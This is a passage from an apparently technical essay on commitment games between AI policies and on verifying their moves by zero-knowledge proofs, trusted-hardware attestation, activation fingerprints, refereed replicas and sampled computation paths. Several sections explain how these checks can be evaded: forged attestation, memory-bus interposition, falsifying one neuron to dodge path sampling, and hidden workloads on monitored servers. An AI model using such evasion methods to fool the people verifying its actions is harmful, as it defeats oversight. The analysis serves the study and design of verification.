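If the hidden answer is D, Row never cooperates again after one defection. Column's best plan after defecting is then to go on defecting, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Steady cooperation is at least as good when

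3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

If the hidden answer is C, Column can defect once, cooperate in the next round while Row punishes it, and then return to mutual cooperation. It gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Steady cooperation is at least as good when

3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

Longer defections don't change this threshold. When δ is at least 1/3, Column loses by delaying its return to cooperation, and if defecting and then returning doesn't benefit Column once, repeating it doesn't either.

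If δ is at least 2/3, steady cooperation is a best reply whatever the hidden entry is. If δ is the chance of another round, a value of 2/3 means the game lasts three rounds on average. Between 1/2 and 2/3, whether steady cooperation is a best reply depends on the hidden entry. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 to Column. One detour is worth 7.7 against a forgiving Row, while permanent defection is worth 6.5 against an unforgiving one. An unforgiving Row would therefore benefit from revealing its fifth entry too.

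The two thresholds are textbook results for tit-for-tat and "grim trigger", which defects forever once the other player defects. The only added step is to require that cooperation be the best reply to both.

Patient players can also sustain cooperation in a repeated game without any proofs. But "both always defect" is another equilibrium, and Column needs the property proof to know in the first round which of the two Row intends to play. Move proofs add little in this example, because Column can compare Row's moves with the four entries it knows. They matter more for a network whose proven properties leave many of its moves undetermined.

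Row can use the same tools to demand more than an equal share. It might prove that it cooperates in three rounds out of four and defects in the fourth as long as Column always cooperates, and that it otherwise defects forever. If Column goes along with this, Row averages 3.5. A very patient Column averages 2.25 by going along and about 1 by refusing, so the proof gives it a reason to cooperate, though on poor terms. If both players commit to this policy before seeing the other's proof, their demands are incompatible, and both defect in the fourth round and never cooperate again.

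### One move each

When the players move only once and at the same time, Row can't respond to an earlier move by Column. Row's policy can only respond to evidence about Column's policy, and Column's policy has to respond to evidence about Row's.

Rules that respond to each other's moves may not determine what happens. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each player promises to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both keep the promises. If one player promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of moves keeps both promises.

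Building the policies up in levels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a level-0 policy always cooperates, a level-1 policy cooperates only with players that prove they are at level 0, a level-2 policy cooperates only with those that prove they are at level 1, and so on. Two players at the same level above 0 defect against each other, because each requires proof that the other is one level lower. Nigel Howard built an infinite hierarchy of responses to responses in 1971, but Kalai and colleagues note that it found few applications, perhaps because it was so complex.

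Their own solution is to let each player choose a "commitment device" that responds to the other player's device, not to the move that device makes. In their example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a spouse can't do better than to hire a flexible lawyer, whichever kind the other spouse hires.

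The example assumes that the lawyers know each other's type. Players with hidden policies can replace that knowledge with proofs of a public condition Q:

*The committed policy cooperates if the other player has given a valid proof that its own commitment satisfies Q, and otherwise defects.*

Q refers to itself, but this causes no problem, because a player applies Q by running a fixed program that checks the other player's proof. The program always gives a definite answer without having to predict the other player's move.

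The players can also keep the self-reference out of the equations they prove. The policy W can take one bit b as input, which is 1 if the other player's proof of Q was valid and 0 if it wasn't. Q then consists only of the equations W(1) = "cooperate" and W(0) = "defect". The rules of the protocol define b, so the policy doesn't need to contain the checking program. This also helps with proof systems in which the checking program depends on the equations. In those systems, the players can write the program only once Q is complete, so Q could not easily contain it.

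The order of events is as follows:

1. The players agree on Q and the checking program.
2. Each registers a commitment to its policy and pays a deposit of more than 2.
3. By a deadline, each publishes a proof that its own commitment satisfies Q.
4. Both players run the checking program on both proofs, which fixes each player's b.
5. Each commits to its move. Once both have done so, they open the moves and prove that each is the committed policy's output for its b.
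6. Each player whose move proof is valid gets its deposit back.

Neither proof in step 3 refers to the other player's policy or proof, so neither player has to wait for the other. Column also gains nothing by waiting to see Row's proof, because Row's policy cooperates only if Column supplies a proof too.

Suppose Column follows these steps. If Row does the same, it gets 3. If Row proves Q and then defects, it gets 5 minus the deposit, which is less than 3. If Row gives no valid proof of Q, Column defects and Row gets at most 1. Row therefore can't gain by deviating, and the same holds for Column.

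Kalai and colleagues prove that the lawyers' arrangement is an equilibrium. The protocol above applies their reasoning to hidden policies, but their paper doesn't prove that it is also an equilibrium. The protocol hides nothing if the policy consists only of W(0) and W(1), because Q reveals both. Secrecy matters when the same commitment also covers other choices, such as the prices a player would offer once both sides have agreed to cooperate. Row then has to prove that Q holds for every value of the policy's other inputs, which is feasible for a short rule but usually not for a large network.

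### The commitment folk theorem

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of a general result. For any finite two-player game, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of devices that can support every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least its threat point. The feasible pairs include those reached by lotteries that coordinate the two players' moves.

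Tennenholtz's program equilibria cover only outcomes in which the players randomize separately. This restriction matters in a game where two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. With separate randomization, the best equal result is 3.125 each on average, when each gives way with probability 3/8. If a shared coin toss decides who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

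In the construction, each player submits a proposed lottery, a fall-back move and a random number between 0 and 1. If the lotteries match, the device adds the random numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. If the lotteries differ, both players make their fall-back moves. In equilibrium, each player chooses a fall-back move that holds the other to its threat point, so neither gains by proposing a different lottery. Neither player can steer the draw, because both contribute to it.

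The players must choose their numbers without seeing each other's. Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes or, for a single coin toss, a cryptographic substitute. In the substitute, each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly tell which, but the player can prove it later by revealing the factors. The coin lands one way if both players chose the same number of factors and the other way if they didn't.

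Commitment is voluntary in these games. A player may make an ordinary move instead, and no device can base its response on which move that player chooses. Cooperation therefore doesn't depend on forcing anyone to commit.

The theorem shows that cooperative equilibria exist, but the players still have to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Talking beforehand usually solves this. Players who want to use Q must also agree on its exact wording.

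The theorem also assumes that each device can recognise the other. With only a commitment C, Column knows that Row has fixed a policy but not which one, as if Row had given secret instructions to an agent. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that such instructions could not really change a game's equilibrium, while Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that they could change the payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium. A property proof largely avoids this dispute because it shows Column the relevant part of Row's policy. Kalai and colleagues leave partly observable commitments to future work.

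A player's choice of device can also convey private information. In another of their examples, treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people have to dig together to get it. They live at two different places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own. If they can't communicate, they find it at most two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that each can choose a "stubborn" device, which stays at home, or a "flexible" one, which goes to a stubborn player's home or, if both are flexible, to the third place. Each chooses "stubborn" exactly when the treasure is at home, so they always find it.

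*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to games with private information in general. In these games, conditional commitments can support every feasible payoff for which the players have reason to take part and report their information honestly. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal private information only under certain conditions. Its folk theorem gives conditions under which the players can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

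### When cryptography can replace ideal commitments

These theorems assume commitments that nobody can break. With real cryptography, a player can guess at the secret without penalty and slightly raise their expected payoff, so Halpern and colleagues ignore negligible gains.

Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, note that even a negligible chance matters if the prize is large enough. Suppose one strategy pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another pays 2^(2k) with probability 2^(−k) and otherwise nothing, where k is the security parameter. The first pays 1 on average and the second pays 2^k. Yet for large k, a player who repeated the second strategy for as long as practical would almost certainly never win.

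They therefore propose comparing average payoffs over a feasible number of plays. A set of strategies is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if no feasible deviation yields a higher average payoff noticeably more often than a lower one. In an ordinary game with fixed, bounded payoffs, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Their main theorem is that an equilibrium with ideal cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real protocols replace the ideal ones.

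The theorem covers protocols whose security depends on facts about the world, such as the difficulty of a computation. It doesn't cover protocols that depend on how people behave, such as those that need most participants to be honest, because self-interested participants may not be. The commitments and proofs in the one-shot protocol depend mainly on hard computations. But the players might keep the register and the deposits on a blockchain that is secure only while most of its operators are honest. The theorem wouldn't cover that part, and someone with enough at stake could bribe the operators.

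When the stakes are modest, a player has almost nothing to gain by trying to forge a proof. If a forgery succeeds with probability 2^−40 and gains Row 2 points, Row's expected gain from trying is less than two trillionths of a point. Players with more at stake can choose a larger security parameter. But a player that literally maximizes its expected payoff might still gamble on a large enough prize, even if the honest strategies form a pseudo-equilibrium.

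### Refusing to prove

A player may refuse to prove anything before the game. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's best move is then to defect, so the threat to defect against a player that offers no proof is credible. Defecting also punishes honest players that can't produce a proof, perhaps because their policy is a network too large for the required property proof.

Refusal during a repeated game is harder to deal with because punishing it also hurts Column. If both players defect forever after one missing proof, each gets 1 per round instead of 3, so Row might expect Column to relent.

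Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) analyse empty threats in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*. In one of their games, the first player picks a number x and sends f(x), where f is a public function that is hard to reverse. The second player replies with a number z. If both numbers are 0, each player gains 2 points, and if exactly one is 0, each loses 2. If neither is 0, the second player wins 1 point from the first if z equals x and loses 1 point to the first if it doesn't. Suppose both players plan to avoid 0 and choose at random. The first seems to have no reason to switch to 0, since it would lose 2 points if the second kept to the plan. But a second player that receives f(0) does best to reply with 0, so the threat to reply with another number is empty.

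Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring each player's strategy to be optimal in every situation, including those that never arise. This requirement is too strict for cryptographic games because, for every commitment, some program happens to have the secret written into it and would do better than any honest strategy. Gradwohl and colleagues instead exclude only threats that the other player could profitably ignore. Their definition applies to two players who move in turn, and they leave the general case of simultaneous moves open.

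Halpern and colleagues show that in finite games with hidden moves, a sequential equilibrium also carries over from sealed envelopes to cryptographic commitments. In a sequential equilibrium, every player acts sensibly in every situation given its beliefs.

Permanent defection after a missing proof is a credible threat by the usual test, because each player's defection is a best reply to the other's. But both players would still gain by agreeing to start afresh, and the threat deters Row less if Row expects them to do so. Column can make the threat more credible by writing the punishment into its own committed policy and proving that the policy contains it. A deposit held under an automatic contract avoids the problem because nobody has to decide whether to punish.

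Harsh penalties also hurt players whose proofs fail by accident. If an honest Row can't produce a valid proof in 5% of rounds and forfeits a deposit of 3 each time, it loses 0.15 points per round on average. Permanent defection after the first failure would end cooperation in about 20 rounds. Row can reduce this risk by playing an exact integer model, and the players can allow a short grace period for late proofs.

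### Walking away

A player may also stop partway through once it sees how the game is going. In the envelope game that Halpern and colleagues describe, the first player can destroy the envelope instead of opening it, but this counts as a loss. Without that rule, the player would open the envelope only when it had won.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, if the rules treat silence as defection and impose no other penalty, Row can defect by saying nothing. If the rules instead cancel the game when Row is silent, Row can escape any result it dislikes. Row therefore has to lose its deposit if it stays silent, and it has to pay that deposit before it receives any of Column's messages.

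In a repeated game, a player can leave after cheating and return under a new name. It can then register a new commitment and prove the same attractive properties as before. If partners start by cooperating with every newcomer that gives such a proof, a player that cheats and leaves every time gets 5 per round, while a steady cooperator gets 3. The discount-factor calculation doesn't apply to the cheating player, because it never stays for the punishment.

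An entry fee can restore the incentive. With a fee F for each new identity, a player who cheats once gains 2 now and pays F in the next round. Cheating therefore gains nothing if δF is at least 2. At δ = 2/3, the fee has to be at least 3, which is what an honest newcomer earns in its first round of cooperation. Players could avoid the fee by tying each commitment to an identity that is hard to replace, but they would then have to trust whoever issues the identities.

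## What do trusted hardware and cheaper checks offer instead?

FlashProve takes between nine seconds and a minute of GPU time to prove a move, depending on whether Row can fill its batches. Other methods produce evidence in milliseconds, but they require Column to trust a chip maker or an outsider, hold a copy of the policy, or accept that more false moves will go undetected.

### Remote attestation

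Trusted hardware provides evidence through remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about the program it is running. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a machine that combines Intel's version of this technology, TDX, with NVIDIA's. The hardware encrypts the program's memory, and its design is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing what is inside. Row could use such a machine to tie its moves to the registered value C:

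1. Row starts a program whose code Column has seen. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and this hash is called the measurement.
2. The program creates a signing key inside its protected memory and passes the public half to the processor.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the public key, and the GPU signs a report on its own state. Certificates link both signatures to the manufacturers' root keys, which forms the chain of trust.
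4. Column checks the signatures and certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. Row loads its policy W and the salt r. The program recomputes C and stops if the value is wrong. For each history h, it then runs W and signs C, h and the move a.

The measurement covers the program but not the policy, so Column can read every line of the program without learning W. C can be an ordinary salted hash, because the program recomputes it at full speed and nobody has to prove that the hash was computed correctly.

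Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Protection reduced the speed of language models by 1 to 3% when the software was configured well, and by 30 to 40% with standard software. It slowed communication with the GPU but not the GPU's calculations. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because it had to cross an encrypted channel. A simulated step with 181 such instructions took 2.41 times as long with protection on, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the instructions into one.

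Trusted hardware may not reach its lowest overhead with a player that reads a long history and answers with one move. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading, and when the answer is short, this exchange takes up a larger share of the total time. On a single GPU, however, longer inputs reduce the overhead, as *EnclaveX* (2026) found with an NVIDIA H200. In the hundred-round game, the model needs about 10 to 13 seconds of GPU time, so even a 40% overhead adds only about 5 seconds, compared with 15.5 minutes for FlashProve's proofs.

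Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of computing. They did not measure how long attestation itself takes, and they assumed that the hardware was secure.

With attestation, Row also doesn't need an integer model. The program can run the floating-point network that Row trained, on histories as long as that network accepts. It can also draw random numbers, or test the policy on thousands of histories and sign only the score. At normal speed, the strictest similarity test in the earlier table would take each player about ten minutes instead of 12 hours.

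### Attacks that the manufacturers exclude

Column's confidence depends on the processor's signing key staying secret, even though Row may own the machine that holds it. Anyone who extracts the key can sign the measurement of an honest program while running a different one, and Column can't detect the substitution.

In October 2025, researchers showed they could read protected data by attaching a device to the connection between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledges the attack on SEV-SNP, its counterpart to TDX, but plans no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". AMD gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to another attack that requires access to the motherboard.

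*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Intel takes the same position. It also reports that the researchers forged a TDX statement with nonsensical measurements, and that Intel's verification accepted the statement at the highest level of trust.

Some attacks need no physical device. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* excludes attacks in which the software managing the machine infers secrets from how a protected program uses shared resources. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw that let a malicious host forge AMD attestation reports by having the motherboard's firmware skip two steps at startup.

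These exclusions are easier to accept in a commercial cloud than in a game. A cloud customer worries about an operator with many customers and a reputation to protect, while Column worries about Row, who profits directly from a false move and can open the machine at home. Row could rent a machine in a data centre it can't enter, but then Column has to trust the data centre as well as the manufacturer. Song adds that attestation relies on the vendor's firmware and works only on particular GPUs, which leaves out Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

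### Running the policy again

If Column holds the weights, it can check a move by running the policy itself. To match Row's result to the last bit, it needs to know Row's hardware, software and batch size. Usually only the batch size changes during play, so Row has to log just one extra number per run, as Cankaya points out. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, so Column doesn't need the same hardware as Row.

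Activation fingerprints don't need an exact match. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that rounding hardly affects the largest intermediate values in a network. For every 32 tokens it writes, the prover takes the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer and stores them with their positions as a 258-byte polynomial. The verifier runs the model on the finished text and compares its own largest values with the stored ones.

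The verifier accepts if at most 38 of the 128 values differ in their power of two and the remaining differences are small. Across different GPUs and software, honest runs differed in at most 28. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. For a model with 13 billion weights, the prover spent 0.26 milliseconds per token and the verifier 81 milliseconds per check. Checking the text is faster than generating it, because the verifier only has to read it.

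The fingerprint shows that the right model read the text, but not that the model wrote it. Ong and colleagues note that a provider can write an answer with a cheap model and then have the expensive one read it to produce valid fingerprints. Row could likewise decide to defect, add that move to the history and run its policy over the result. Column has already computed the policy's scores for the move, so it can catch this by checking them.

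Small changes are harder to detect, and Ong and colleagues expect that detecting slight fine-tuning will need a more sensitive test. A user might also search for inputs that make honest runs fail.

Re-running the policy to check a move works well when the policy is public. If the policy is secret, Row would have to give its weights to an auditor who keeps them from Column and reports honestly to both players. The auditor could leak the weights, as Goethe's lawyer leaked his secret, and the weights are more valuable.

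### Two replicas and a referee

The verifier can avoid running the policy if two other parties run it and at least one of them is honest. If they report the same move, the verifier accepts it. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step where their calculations differ and checks only that step.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* adapts this method, known as refereed delegation, to neural networks. Each replica lists the value of every neuron in order, attaches to each value a hash of all the earlier ones, and commits to the list. The referee then asks both replicas for the middle entry. If the two entries match, the hashes show that everything before them matches too, so the first difference is in the second half. Otherwise, it is at the middle or earlier. Each question halves the range left to search, so finding the first difference in a list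 of a billion values takes about 30 questions.

The search ends at a neuron where the replicas agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. The referee opens that neuron's weights from the commitment to the policy and calculates the output. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum settle disputes in a similar way.

The referee computes very little and sees only a few weights, but both replicas need the whole policy. Row can't supply both replicas, because they would agree on the same false move. It would have to give its policy to an independent operator it can't bribe. The two replicas would also need matching arithmetic, or a rounding difference between honest replicas would start a dispute.

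### Opening a random path

The main protocol in the same paper needs only Row and Column. Before the game, Row arranges its weights in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes like Sable's, and publishes the top hash. For each move:

1. Row runs the network and builds a second tree over the execution trace, meaning the value of every neuron. It sends the top hash and the move.
2. Column chooses a random path from an output neuron back to the history, with one neuron in each layer.
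3. For each neuron on the path, Row opens the values and weights that feed into it, with the hashes that link them to the two trees.
4. Column recalculates each neuron on the path and accepts if the results match.

Suppose the history gives the inputs 1 and 2, and the four neurons in the hidden layer have the values 2, 1, 3 and 1. Cooperation's score is the sum of all four, which is 7. Defection's score is the first value plus twice the fourth, which is 4. If the path runs from cooperation through the third neuron, Column first checks that 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7. The third neuron adds the two inputs, so Column then checks that 1 + 2 = 3.

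Row only hashes values that it has already computed and proves nothing about the arithmetic. The researchers compared this with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, running both on the same consumer GPU:

| | Sampled path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 ms | 388.3 s |
| Proof size | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Checking time | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |

#### The statistical assumption

A single sampled path covers a tiny part of the computation, so the protocol assumes trace separation, meaning that two networks with clearly different outputs also differ in many of their internal values. The paper proves that a dishonest prover who runs another model escapes detection with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. The first term, ε₁, is the chance that the traces are too similar despite different outputs, and ε₂ is the chance that the sampled path misses a real difference. No theorem bounds these numbers for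 actual networks, so the researchers estimated the separation by experiment.

They compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which has almost the same weights. On 25 short texts, the average discrepancy along the paths grew from about 0.01 in the first block of layers to 0.27 in the last. An honest trace would give zero apart from rounding. They also tried to forge traces. In one attack, they adjusted the network's inputs by gradient descent until the output looked right. None of about 3.5 million sampled paths had a discrepancy below 0.37. In another, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the internal values to fit. That reduced the smallest discrepancy to 0.031, which a strict check would still catch.

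A player who wants to change one move can attack better by concentrating the change in a single neuron. In the example, Row claims that the fourth hidden value is 6 instead of 1. Cooperation's score becomes 2 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 12 and defection's becomes 2 + 12 = 14, so Row defects. Both scores are consistent with the claimed hidden values, so Column notices the lie only if its path goes through the fourth neuron, which happens one time in four.

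More generally, the paper states that a single path can't guarantee a detection probability above 1/N, where N is the number of neurons in the widest layer. With a layer of 4,096 neurons, as in Llama-2-7B, only a deposit of more than 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 points would deter Row, which is about what Row would earn in 2,700 rounds of mutual cooperation. Column could instead sample more paths, but it would need about 18,900 for a 99% chance of detection. The researchers leave security against arbitrary cheating by language models as an open problem.

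Column also has to choose the path itself after receiving the top hash. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, Row could make attempts privately, and its first would fail only one time in 4,096.

The protocol suits a customer who suspects that a provider routinely substitutes a cheaper model, because such a provider falsifies most of the computation in every answer and the customer can test many answers.

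#### The disclosed weights

Every opened path reveals weights to Column. In the test on Llama-2-7B, about half of each proof, roughly 3 MB before compression, consisted of weights and their hashes. The whole model is about 14 GB, so after several thousand moves Column would have most of the policy. The opened values also show how the network processed the history.

The researchers suggest that Row could keep the openings secret and prove in zero knowledge that they satisfy the equations. They expect this to take much less time than zkLLM because the proof would cover only the path, but they have not built it.

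### Test tokens that the prover can't see

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* builds on methods that let a server run a network on a text without being able to read it. One of them, secure multi-party computation, splits the data among several computers so that none of them holds all of it. If a user already accepts the extra computation this privacy requires, checking the result adds little more.

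In the first of the paper's two protocols, the user inserts three test tokens at random positions in the text and sets the network's attention so that the test tokens and the real ones do not attend to each other. The server returns scores for every position, and the user compares those for the test tokens with a table that a trusted party computed in advance. Honest runs on different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's measure of distance, while one more training step changed the scores by at least 471.

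The server can't tell which positions hold the test tokens. When three are added to a text of 100 tokens, it has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing all three positions. This protects well against substituting a cheaper model, which changes every score, but poorly against a single false move. Row could falsify only the scores at the last position, which determine the move, and Column would notice only if a test token were there, a chance of 3 in 103.

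The protocols also assume that the weights are public. Column would receive the scores first and so know Row's move before Row did, which is unacceptable when both players move at once.

The paper reports that its second protocol, which adds noise, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof of Llama-2-7B. That comparison predates FlashProve, so the protocol is probably no longer faster than full proofs.

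### Combining the methods

For a player with a secret policy, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What Column must trust | What Column must hold | Is the policy secret from Column? | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | Hard computations | C | Yes | 9 to 59 s per move (FlashProve) |
| Attestation | Manufacturers and whoever has access to the machine | C and the expected measurement | Yes | 1 to 40% of running time |
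| Re-running or fingerprints | Only its own computer | The weights | No | One more run by Column |
| Replicas and referee | One honest replica | C | Mostly, but the replicas know it | One more run, plus any dispute |
| Sampled path | Trace separation | C | Less with every move | About 18 ms per move |
| Hidden test tokens | The privacy method and the author of the table | The table of scores | No | Depends on the privacy method |

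Only full proofs and attestation keep the policy secret from everyone but Row, and they have different weaknesses. Row could therefore attest every move and give full proofs for a few that Column picks at random after the game. Proving 5 of 100 moves one at a time takes FlashProve about 5 minutes, compared with 98 for all of them. If Row has broken the chip and plays one false move, it has a 5% chance of being caught, so a deposit of more than 40 points deters it. The deposit would be Column's only protection without the chip, which also forces Row to carry out a hardware attack before it can gain anything.

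Combining attestation with FlashProve gives up one advantage of attestation, because FlashProve can prove only an integer model's moves and the attested program has to run that same model. The random choice of rounds to check must come after Row has committed to all its moves. Otherwise, Row could cheat in just the rounds that Column won't check.

Another combination puts the re-running inside trusted hardware. Row sends its encrypted weights to an attested program on Column's machine, which runs the policy and reports only whether the move was right. Column no longer has to worry that Row has tampered with the chip, but Row's weights are now at risk of extraction by Column, because whoever owns the machine is in the best position to attack it.

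None of these methods reveals what else Row runs. Song's proofs, for example, show that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine produced it or what other machines were doing. Row might run a second network that studies Column's moves, or play other games under another name with a policy that always defects. Cankaya considers this kind of hidden work on monitored servers, where unreported requests can run alongside reported ones. An inspector who knows the exact batch size can detect the unreported requests from the rounding errors, but only on machines the inspector knows about.
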